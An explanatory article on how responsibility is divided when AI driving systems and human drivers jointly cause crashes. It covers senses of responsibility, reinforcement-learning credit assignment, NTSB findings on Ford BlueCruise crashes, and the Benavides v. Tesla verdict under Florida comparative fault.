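# Assigning responsibility when an AI system and people jointly cause harm

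## The question and the terms it needs

Some harms occur only when both an AI system and a person fail. The system gives a wrong output and the person who should have caught it does not, or the person errs and the system fails to stop the error. Lawyers, moral philosophers, accident investigators and machine-learning researchers study how to assign responsibility for co-produced harms, which are harms to which both an AI system's outputs and human decisions contributed. In the clearest examples, a human supervises and can overrule an AI controller, an AI system whose outputs directly steer a vehicle, a computer system or some other process.

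Suppose that Dana, a courier, is driving a company car on a motorway. The car is steering itself and holding its speed at 70 miles per hour, and the manual requires the driver to watch the road the whole time. A van has broken down in the lane ahead. The car's software does not brake. Dana is reading an address on the dashboard screen, so she does not brake either, and the car hits the van and injures the van's driver. The crash would not have happened if the software had braked or if Dana had looked up in time.

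Asking who is responsible for this crash could mean at least four things:

1. Who contributed to it causally?
2. Who deserves blame, in the sense of a moral judgement that an agent acted wrongly and deserves criticism for it?
3. Who has to pay? This is a matter of liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it.
4. Whose behaviour should change, so that the next car stops?

In Dana's case, the questions have different answers. Dana, the software and the van all helped cause the harm. Dana deserves some of the blame, since watching the road was her job and nothing stopped her from doing it. Her employer may well have to pay even if it did nothing wrong, because under vicarious liability an employer typically answers in civil law for the wrongs of its employees. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists this rule among those relevant to AI.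 As for the fourth question, a better braking program can reach every car that runs it, while lecturing Dana makes only one driver more careful.

Official investigators also separate the questions. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, names the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of two crashes much like Dana's, but addresses its new recommendations to Ford and to federal regulators.

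### Four senses of one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He drinks every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, but he says the winter storms were responsible. Doctors think he is sane, and so responsible for his actions. The courts find him legally responsible for the deaths, and he is also morally responsible for them. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility.

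Porter and colleagues adapt the scheme to AI. They take the capacities of normal adults for granted, split moral from legal responsibility, and end up with these four senses:

- An actor is causally responsible for a harm if it was one of the harm's causes. It need not have been the main one. Storms qualify, and so does software.
- Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues think a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties.
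- Legal liability has conditions that vary with the branch of law. For negligence, the actor must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty.
- Moral responsibility requires that the actor caused the harm, could practically have chosen otherwise (the control condition) and could reasonably have foreseen the result (the knowledge condition). To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care.

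On this account causing a harm is necessary for both blame and liability and sufficient for neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* has the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, and it is doubtful that they deserve blame. Dana's position would move in that direction if the car had stopped for every previous obstacle and nothing in the manual had warned her about stationary vehicles. (Her employer is a slightly awkward fit for the scheme, since it pays for a wrong that someone else committed.)

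Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have duties, owe money or deserve blame. No legal system treats it as a person, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They describe this as the standard position in law and the dominant one in philosophy. If they are right, an AI controller can be part of the answer to only two of the four questions, those about causes and about whose behaviour should change, and only people or institutions can be blamed or made to pay. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible. Others fear what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

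None of Hart's senses quite captures the fourth question. The philosopher Moritz Schlick came closest in 1930, and he thought it was the only question about responsibility. He wrote that asking who is responsible means asking about "the correct point of application of the motive", or whom to punish or reward to get the desired effect. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through R. Jay Wallace, is that blame is a response to the particular person who did wrong, whereas an approach that counts only benefits considers the effects on anyone the response might influence. In exceptional cases, that approach could justify treating a person as blameworthy when everyone involved knows the person is innocent. Making an example of Dana might frighten thousands of other drivers into watching the road, and it might work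 just as well if she had been blameless.

That objection seems right about people, but it is much weaker when applied to software, which on the standard view has no claim to fair treatment. Although Schlick's formula is a poor account of blame, it describes fairly well what an engineer does when correcting a program.

### What the levels of driving automation ask of the human

Whether Dana did her job depends on what her job was, and for cars an engineering standard defines that job. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, sorts driving automation into six levels in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which it publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. At Level 0 the car offers at most warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking. At Level 1 the system controls either steering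 or speed. At Level 5 it drives everywhere, under all conditions. Most disputes about shared responsibility concern the levels in between, which the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, summarises in *Levels of Automation*.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do | Who had the task of avoiding the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly, notice hazards and system failures, and step in without a prompt | The driver |
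| 3, conditional automation | Handles the whole driving task while it is on | Stay available and take over when the system asks | The system, unless it had already asked the driver to take over |
| 4, high automation | Handles the whole task within limited service areas, including its own failures | Nothing; the human is a passenger | The system |

Dana's car was at Level 2. The levels describe the role each party is meant to have, whatever that party actually does. In the standard's own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it. So the level determines whose duty it was to brake, but not how much blame the person deserves for failing, because a standard can assign a role that people are bad at performing. Porter and colleagues give the example of requiring a human to take over from an automated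 vehicle instantaneously, which they call unrealistic. Level 2 instead requires unbroken attention to a machine that usually works, and in both crashes the NTSB found overreliance, which means trusting an automated system so much that one stops checking it properly.

Private cars are also still in the middle of the scale. NHTSA describes Level 3 features as not widely available to consumers and Level 4 features as not available to them at all. The trade journalist Lynn Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors will introduce its eyes-off system on a 2028 model. Driverless taxis are a separate market, and their fleets are growing on three continents, according to Walford's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026). The same roundup reports that Ford aims to offer a hands-free system on an electric pickup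 that costs $28,350, so systems that a person must supervise are getting cheaper.

### Rewards, penalties and the credit assignment problem

Engineers can change an AI controller by rewriting its code, and increasingly they change it by training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) calls the program being trained the agent. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A penalty is a negative reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the policy is a neural network, an algorithm typically works out which small changes to the network's internal numbers would raise that total (the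 gradient), makes them, and repeats the process. A corrective signal is any reward, penalty or training example that people use to change an AI system's later behaviour.

The total that matters for a decision at step *t* is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

Suppose the car's software makes ten decisions a second, a crash carries a penalty of 100 points, and γ is 0.9. The decision at the moment of impact receives the full penalty of 100. A decision one second earlier receives 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, and one three seconds earlier receives about 4. Yet the error that caused the crash may well have come three seconds before impact, when the software mistook the van for a road sign, and by the last half-second no braking could have helped. The penalty depends only on how many steps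 before the crash a decision was made, regardless of whether it caused the crash. Enough repetitions can correct this, because once a crash is unavoidable, every option ends equally badly and none looks better than another. But real feedback is often late, noisy and sparse, as Pignatelli and colleagues stress, and it would be unacceptable to let cars crash thousands of times to get a reliable average.

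The temporal credit assignment problem is to work out which step in a long series earned the result. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 56 methods that address it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. An agent may take from ten to more than a hundred turns on a task and get one reward at the end. If training spreads that reward evenly across the turns, a wrong request to a software tool at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions that followed it.

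More records do not always help assign credit, as Zhang shows with a small proof. Suppose an agent takes action A whenever some hidden condition holds and action B whenever it does not, and every run succeeds. The record fits two possible worlds. In one, A always works and B would have failed whenever the condition held, so A deserves the credit. In the other, B always works and A would have failed whenever the condition was absent, so B deserves the credit. No quantity of logs can distinguish these worlds. Somebody has to restore the same situation and try the other action, or have good independent grounds for assuming what would have happened. After a motorway crash, the situation can be restored only in simulation.

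The problem also arises across agents, when several share one reward and it is unclear whose actions earned it. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the task as identifying what each agent's action contributed to the common reward, and calls an efficient, scalable solution an open question. Only 4 of Zhang's 56 methods deal with several agents. One difficulty is that agents affect one another. In *COSAC* (2026), which treats teams whose members act in a fixed order, an agent's credit includes both its direct contribution and its effect on the agents that act after it. Another difficulty is the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that cannot tell what it contributed to the shared reward may become complacent, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023). Dana looks much like a lazy agent when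 she leaves the braking to the car, although her behavior developed differently from that of a program that receives a shared reward.

### Why a person in the pair makes it harder

Methods for teams of programs usually assume that an engineer can train every member, but in the case of Dana and her car, the engineer can train only the car.

Drivers adapt to changes in the software. If the manufacturer improves the braking so that the car stops for nearly everything, drivers may watch the road less and be less ready to respond when the braking fails. A penalty chosen for the software based on how drivers behaved last year could then be too large or too small. Drivers also can't be trained by gradient descent. Instructions, alarms, fines, insurance premiums and the design of the car can change their behavior, but only slowly and imprecisely. Most drivers who look at screens never hit anything,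 so they never learn from a crash, which would teach them the most.

Fairness also matters. An engineer can penalise a program for an outcome it could not have avoided, and at worst this wastes training or distorts what the program learns, but it is unjust to penalise a person who lacked control or knowledge, even if the penalty works. So the best corrective signal for the software has to be calculated separately, and is not just the blame left over after Dana's share. A penalty large enough to teach the car to brake need not reduce her blame at all.

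The evidence on these questions comes from several fields. Crash investigations establish what the system and the person each did, and in what order. Court rulings and statutes determine who pays. Case histories show who or what has been blamed in practice, and experiments measure how ordinary people assign blame, which may not be how it should be assigned. Formal theories of causation supply tests for the first question, and the economics of incentives predicts how a rule about who pays will change what people and companies do. Evidence about the AI system comes from how developers train driving systems, incident reports about AI agents, and studies of how corrective signals affect a model's behaviour.

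## What crash investigators conclude

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. It works out what happened, publishes a finding of probable cause, and sends recommendations to whoever could prevent the next accident. It cannot fine a carmaker, order a recall or write a safety rule. Recipients don't have to act on its recommendations, but if they do nothing, the Board publicly grades their response as unacceptable. In 2017, after investigating its first fatal crash of a car using partial driving automation, near Williston, Florida, the Board asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to decide what data such cars must record, and it was still asking in March 2026.

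In its findings on road crashes, the NTSB first names the probable cause and then any contributing factors. Its report on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system gives no test for deciding which category a failure belongs in, and it assigns no percentages to either. So a finding of probable cause does not imply that a party was more than half responsible.

The Board's finding of probable cause doesn't assign blame either. *Nature of investigation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes these investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, whose purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Ford took part in both BlueCruise investigations as a party, alongside the local police, and its technicians decoded much of the evidence. Companies would presumably help less if plaintiffs could use the resulting report against them, but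 federal law bars anyone from using any part of a Board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The Code's *Definitions* (2011) distinguishes the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. A jury can therefore learn from a factual report how fast a car was going, but not what the Board concluded from it.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

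On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB found that neither the Ford's driver nor the car had braked or swerved. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had come up behind the Honda a few seconds earlier and changed lanes in time.

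BlueCruise uses a camera to track where the driver is looking. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver spent four seconds looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, and one second looking at the road. He alternated between the two, looking at the screen for at most 1.6 seconds at a time and the road for at most 0.4.

The car gave no warning during those five seconds because its timer triggered an alert only after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer to zero. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at the screen for 4.8 seconds and the road for 0.2, watching the road only 4% of the time, and never get an alert. The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen were much shorter than five seconds, and the system classed him as attentive, with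 medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer looks away, but he could end each alert just by looking back at the road.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must warn the driver after three continuous seconds, and must also detect when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. That rule would have counted the glances that Ford's timer discarded, but it is hard to say whether a warning would have come soon enough. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. (The look that set off the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact, so the total really belongs to a slightly longer period.)

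The car's failure was largely due to its design. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and sudden, unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that still works above that speed, but it brakes only when radar and camera data together indicate with high confidence that the obstacle is real. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to detect a stationary vehicle with that much confidence in conditions like these, at night and at high speed.

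Whether the driver is to blame depends partly on what he knew about the system (the knowledge condition). The Board judged him familiar with BlueCruise because he had bought the car new and it had covered more than 11,000 miles. He knew that he had to watch the road. But the owner's manual did not mention that cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and ordinary driving would seldom have revealed it.

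Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help its driver, and both men died. Once again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver had braked. The NTSB estimates that the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre. The legal limit is 0.08.

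This time the camera logged the driver looking at the windscreen for five unbroken seconds. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators suspected that the system could not tell a phone in that position from the road. They put another driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the image, and had him look at a phone held upright and then sideways. Both times the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The test shows that the car would have let the driver in the crash use a phone without an alert, but not that she was using one, and the Board says only that she likely was.

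Speed made the Philadelphia crash worse. The car had a form of cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and caps the speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. The car didn't record whether this feature was on, so investigators had to infer that it was off. Its most permissive setting allowed 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in that work zone, and the car was going faster. For a car approaching at 71 mph, the Hyundai would have been in view for about 5 seconds if no other traffic blocked it, compared with 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. The sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5.

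By studying a single crash closely, investigators can establish how each safeguard failed and sometimes estimate what a better one would have done. A new federal standard, which most new cars must meet from September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle completely at speeds up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car would have to start braking hard at least 146 feet away to do that. If the San Antonio car had braked at the same distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. According to crash research the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in such a collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The standard does not guarantee this result, since above 62 mph it requires only that the brakes activate.

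### Causes and remedies side by side

Here are the two findings, in paraphrase:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond to the stationary vehicle because he was distracted, likely by the navigation system. The distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. | The driver did not respond to the stationary vehicles because of alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. The distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. |
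| Contributing factors | The car's automation, including its emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle. The Honda was standing in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Ford had not properly integrated its speed management with its automation, so the car permitted excessive speed. |

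The driver comes first in both findings, although overreliance on the automation is already part of the explanation there. Further down, the findings differ in a way that is hard to explain. The San Antonio finding includes the car's failure to detect the obstacle as a contributing factor. The Philadelphia finding omits this, even though emergency braking failed to activate there too, and instead includes a design decision by Ford.

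The recommendations run in a different direction. From the two crashes together, the Board drew six new ones, and the NTSB (2026) sent them out in April with a request for replies within 90 days:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, covering matters such as maximum speeds and which safety systems must run together.
- NHTSA should require three things of new cars with partial automation: automatic notice to the manufacturer after a reportable crash, recording of automation data, and better driver monitoring.
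- Ford should make its monitoring count accumulated short glances and distinguish the road from a phone in front of it. It should also keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and set tighter limits on speeding.

The Board also repeated an older request that NHTSA require technology to stop drunk people from driving. It addressed nothing to drivers.

The Board recommends that Ford stop drivers from turning off emergency braking while they use BlueCruise, although both drivers in these crashes had left it on. That makes sense if a recommendation is a judgement about which change would prevent future harm, regardless of who or what failed before.

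The NTSB focuses on design for practical reasons. It argues that warnings against disengagement have had limited effect, and that decades of research show people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. Disengagement also varies by product. In a survey it cites, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving. In an NTSB press release (2026), chairwoman Jennifer Homendy likewise said that manufacturers and federal regulators must make these systems safe.

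The Board seems to put the driver first in the cause because watching for hazards is the driver's task at Level 2, even though people are bad at it. Its earlier investigations of partial automation also found driver inattention among the probable causes. These two drivers did worse than ordinary human weakness would explain. One had received two alerts within half a minute, and the other was drunk and speeding. In both cases a driver ahead had avoided the stopped vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. The San Antonio case is less clear-cut, because the driver was sober and Ford had installed the monitoring system to catch the kind of lapse he had.

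### When the failures come in a different order

In both Ford crashes, the driver and the car failed at the same time by doing nothing. In other crashes, one party acts first and changes what the other can do.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a brick house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told authorities he had been using the car's automation, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB's preliminary findings support his account, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The pedal was at 100%, which overrode the automation, and the car was going more than 70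 mph when it crashed.

The pedal data corrected the first account of the crash, but they don't settle who was responsible. The driver says that he switched on the automation while changing the music and then passed out. Authorities found no alcohol in his system. If he did lose consciousness before his foot pressed the accelerator, he lacked the control that blame requires. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July. The woman's family is suing both him and Tesla, arguing in part that the car should have detected the end of the road and stopped. Even if the driver alone caused the override, it remains an open question whether a car should be designed to obey a fully pressed accelerator on a residential street. The NTSB said in June that its final report, with a probable cause, would take 12 to 24 months.

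In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Unlike the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the taxi had no safety driver on board.

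Because these events happened in sequence, some of the injuries can be separated, as well as the failures. The first driver, who fled, caused the initial impact, and without it the taxi would not have hit the pedestrian. But she was dragged because the software then moved the taxi when the safe course was to stay still. The first driver's serious wrongdoing did not remove the need to correct that behaviour, and Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles to do so.

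### Missing recordings and the last second before impact

Investigators can reconstruct a sequence only if something recorded it. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the Ford's sensor data and images of the road kept nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found the reason. The car also sent data to Ford, but this stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the module worked but was designed to keep only the last two seconds. That was too little to tell whether the car ahead of the Ford, which had swerved around the stopped vehicles, had blocked the driver's view of them until it was too late.

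US law does not require cars to record how their automation was operating. The federal rule on crash recorders covers basics such as speed and braking. NHTSA extended the recording period from 5 seconds to 20 in 2024 but added nothing about automation. The Board notes that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Since 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

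A related problem is that automation can switch off just before a crash. In June 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's partial automation, had hit stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. Some critics suspected that Tesla wanted to be able to say the system was off when the car crashed. A more ordinary explanation is that a system may stop once it detects, too late, a situation it cannot handle. The average alone does not show which explanation is right.

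A driver can do very little when the automation switches off just before a crash. Suppose a system steers a car towards a stopped lorry at 70 mph and switches off 0.8 seconds before impact, when the car is about 80 feet away. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked up from a screen took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. The driver is formally in control for the last 80 feet but has no realistic chance of avoiding the lorry. A regulator who counted only crashes with the automation on at impact would classify this one as manual driving.

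A reporting window solves this problem. Under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021, manufacturers must report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash meets one of several conditions, such as a death or an airbag deployment. A crash still counts if the system switched off in the last second. But the window also includes crashes in which the driver took over in good time and then made an unrelated mistake. It would include the Texas crash if the driver pressed the accelerator less than 30 seconds before hitting the house. A report under the order therefore shows that the system was in use shortly before the crash, but not whether the system helped cause it.

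The order also works only if manufacturers find out about crashes and describe them fully. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on a forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Cruise knew about its crash immediately, but its early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

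Gaps like these make the totals almost useless for comparing manufacturers. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. This roughly 70-fold difference does not measure how dangerous the systems are, because the totals are not adjusted for how many miles people drove with each one. Tesla also learns of most of its crashes from data that its cars transmit, whereas Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

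Crash investigations cannot show whether partial automation lowers the crash rate, however many the NTSB carries out, because they begin with a crash. If a driver notices a stopped car that the automation has missed and brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. Estimating a crash rate requires comparing groups of cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The NTSB reports that the institute found no lower crash rate for the cars with partial automation. Those cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse.

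## How courts and statutes divide liability

A court that awards damages has to decide who pays and how much, while an investigator can name several causes of a crash without weighing them. The best-documented example involving an AI controller is *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

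### The Key Largo crash and the claims against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office, a trip of about 100 miles, with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he dropped his phone during a call with an airline and bent down to pick it up. The road ended just ahead at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. The car ran the stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely hurt.

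McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph, the speed limit, and then used the accelerator to go faster, according to CleanTechnica (2025). In that car, pressing the accelerator stops the cruise control from braking. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) counted five warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash, all about holding the wheel, watching the road, or cruise control not braking. The car did not warn of the collision itself or activate its emergency braking, although it had correctly detected that it was heading off the drivable road, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026).

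A driver who ignored enough of these warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family argued that the car had three design defects and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla had an answer to each argument:

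| The plaintiffs' theory | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on any road, although the instructions limited it to divided highways without cross traffic. A location-based block (a geofence) would have kept it off this one. | McGee drove the road every week, knew the stop sign was there, and would have driven recklessly without Autopilot too. |
| The car checked for hands on the wheel, not eyes on the road, and a driver could clear a strikeout too easily. | His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Only speculation supports the claim that a camera would have made him look up. |
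| Emergency braking covered only hazards in the car's own lane. | No car on sale in 2019 could have avoided this crash, and braking for objects outside the lane causes false alarms. |
| The warnings were inadequate, partly because the manual was available only on the touchscreen. | McGee never read the manual, and the danger was obvious anyway. |

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the other, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Both tests are based on the technical knowledge available at the time of manufacture, so the jury had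 to compare the Tesla with what was possible in 2019.

Tesla's broader defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. According to the Associated Press, Tesla's lawyer pointed out in closing that McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and argued that the dropped phone was the only cause.

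This argument shows what was different that night, but it doesn't show that nothing else was necessary for the crash. A but-for cause is an act without which the harm would not have happened, and one crash can have several. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout after that evening's strikeout would have prevented the crash. If so, the short lockout was also a but-for cause. Tesla attacked this testimony as speculative, with some reason, since people also drop phones in cars without automation. But McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom cited his testimony in June 2025 when she ruled that his bad driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, and that a jury could find the defects a "substantial factor". She dismissed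 two other claims, for defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, before the trial.

### From percentages to dollars

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) breaks down into $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's bill follows from these figures:

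| | Jury's figure | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | 33%, or $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | 33%, or $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | All of it |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

The widely reported $43 million in compensatory damages is the figure after the 33% reduction, although news accounts differ on this. Insurance Journal says that jurors awarded $19.5 million and $23.1 million, which makes Tesla's share sound like the full losses. Early versions of the Associated Press story made the opposite mistake and said that Tesla had to pay $329 million. The judgment, which Tesla quotes in its motion, resolves the discrepancy by ordering Tesla to pay 33% of the plaintiffs' total damages.

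McGee's 67% share comes to $86.43 million. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that he was not a defendant and will not pay it. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

Tesla doesn't have to cover McGee's share because Florida applies comparative fault without joint and several liability in negligence actions. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the full amount from any one liable party, even if another can't or won't pay, and that party could then try to recover the excess from the others. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), each party in a negligence action is instead liable only for its own percentage. Product liability counts as a negligence action for this purpose, as HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* explains. Joint and several liability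 survives for only a few kinds of case, such as intentional wrongs.

Dana's motorway crash shows the difference. Suppose that the injured van driver has lost $100,000 and that a jury, leaving Dana's employer aside, finds her 60% at fault and the carmaker 40%. If each pays only its own share, the carmaker owes $40,000, and if Dana has no money or insurance, the van driver is $60,000 short. Under joint and several liability, he can collect all $100,000 from the carmaker, which must then try to recover $60,000 from Dana. The percentages are the same under both rules, but the choice of rule determines whether the victim or the carmaker bears the risk that Dana can't pay.

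Suppose instead that Dana was hurt, with the same losses and percentages. Some states would let her recover 40% of her losses from the carmaker. Florida's current statute would give her nothing, because it bars recovery by anyone who is more than 50% at fault for their own harm, according to FindLaw's *Florida Statutes Title XLV. Torts § 768.81. Comparative fault* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most states would likewise give nothing to a driver in McGee's position who sued over his own injuries. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. So the 33% finding that costs Tesla $42.57 million when the victims are bystanders would usually cost it nothing if the victim were the driver.

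Florida's rules for dividing liability developed in cases that did not involve AI. In *Fabre v. Marin*, a passenger, Mrs Marin, sued the Fabres over a collision, and the jury found Mrs Fabre and Mrs Marin's husband each 50% at fault. The Florida Supreme Court held that the husband's share counted even though he was not a defendant, so the Fabres owed only half of Mrs Marin's $350,000 in non-economic damages. Tesla benefited from the same principle when a jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, who was not a defendant at the trial.

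Carmakers were once in a worse position. In *D'Amario v. Ford* (2001), the same court held that when a defect makes the injuries from a crash worse, the jury should not reduce the manufacturer's share because of the driver who caused the crash. The court reasoned that the manufacturer was liable only for the extra injury, which was separate from the initial crash much as the dragging in the Cruise case was separate from the first impact. The legislature overruled the decision in 2011. In a note that the Florida Senate prints with the statute, it called the decision a minority view that failed to apportion fault.

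### Why the punitive damages were not divided

Two parties can split compensatory damages, which repay a loss, but punitive damages punish one defendant for its own conduct. To award them, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by Tesla, meaning a conscious disregard for the safety of others. It then chose an amount by considering Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its financial resources. McGee's percentage of responsibility affects neither the decision to award punitive damages nor their amount. As a result, Tesla owes almost twice the plaintiffs' entire losses, even though the jury found it 33% responsible.

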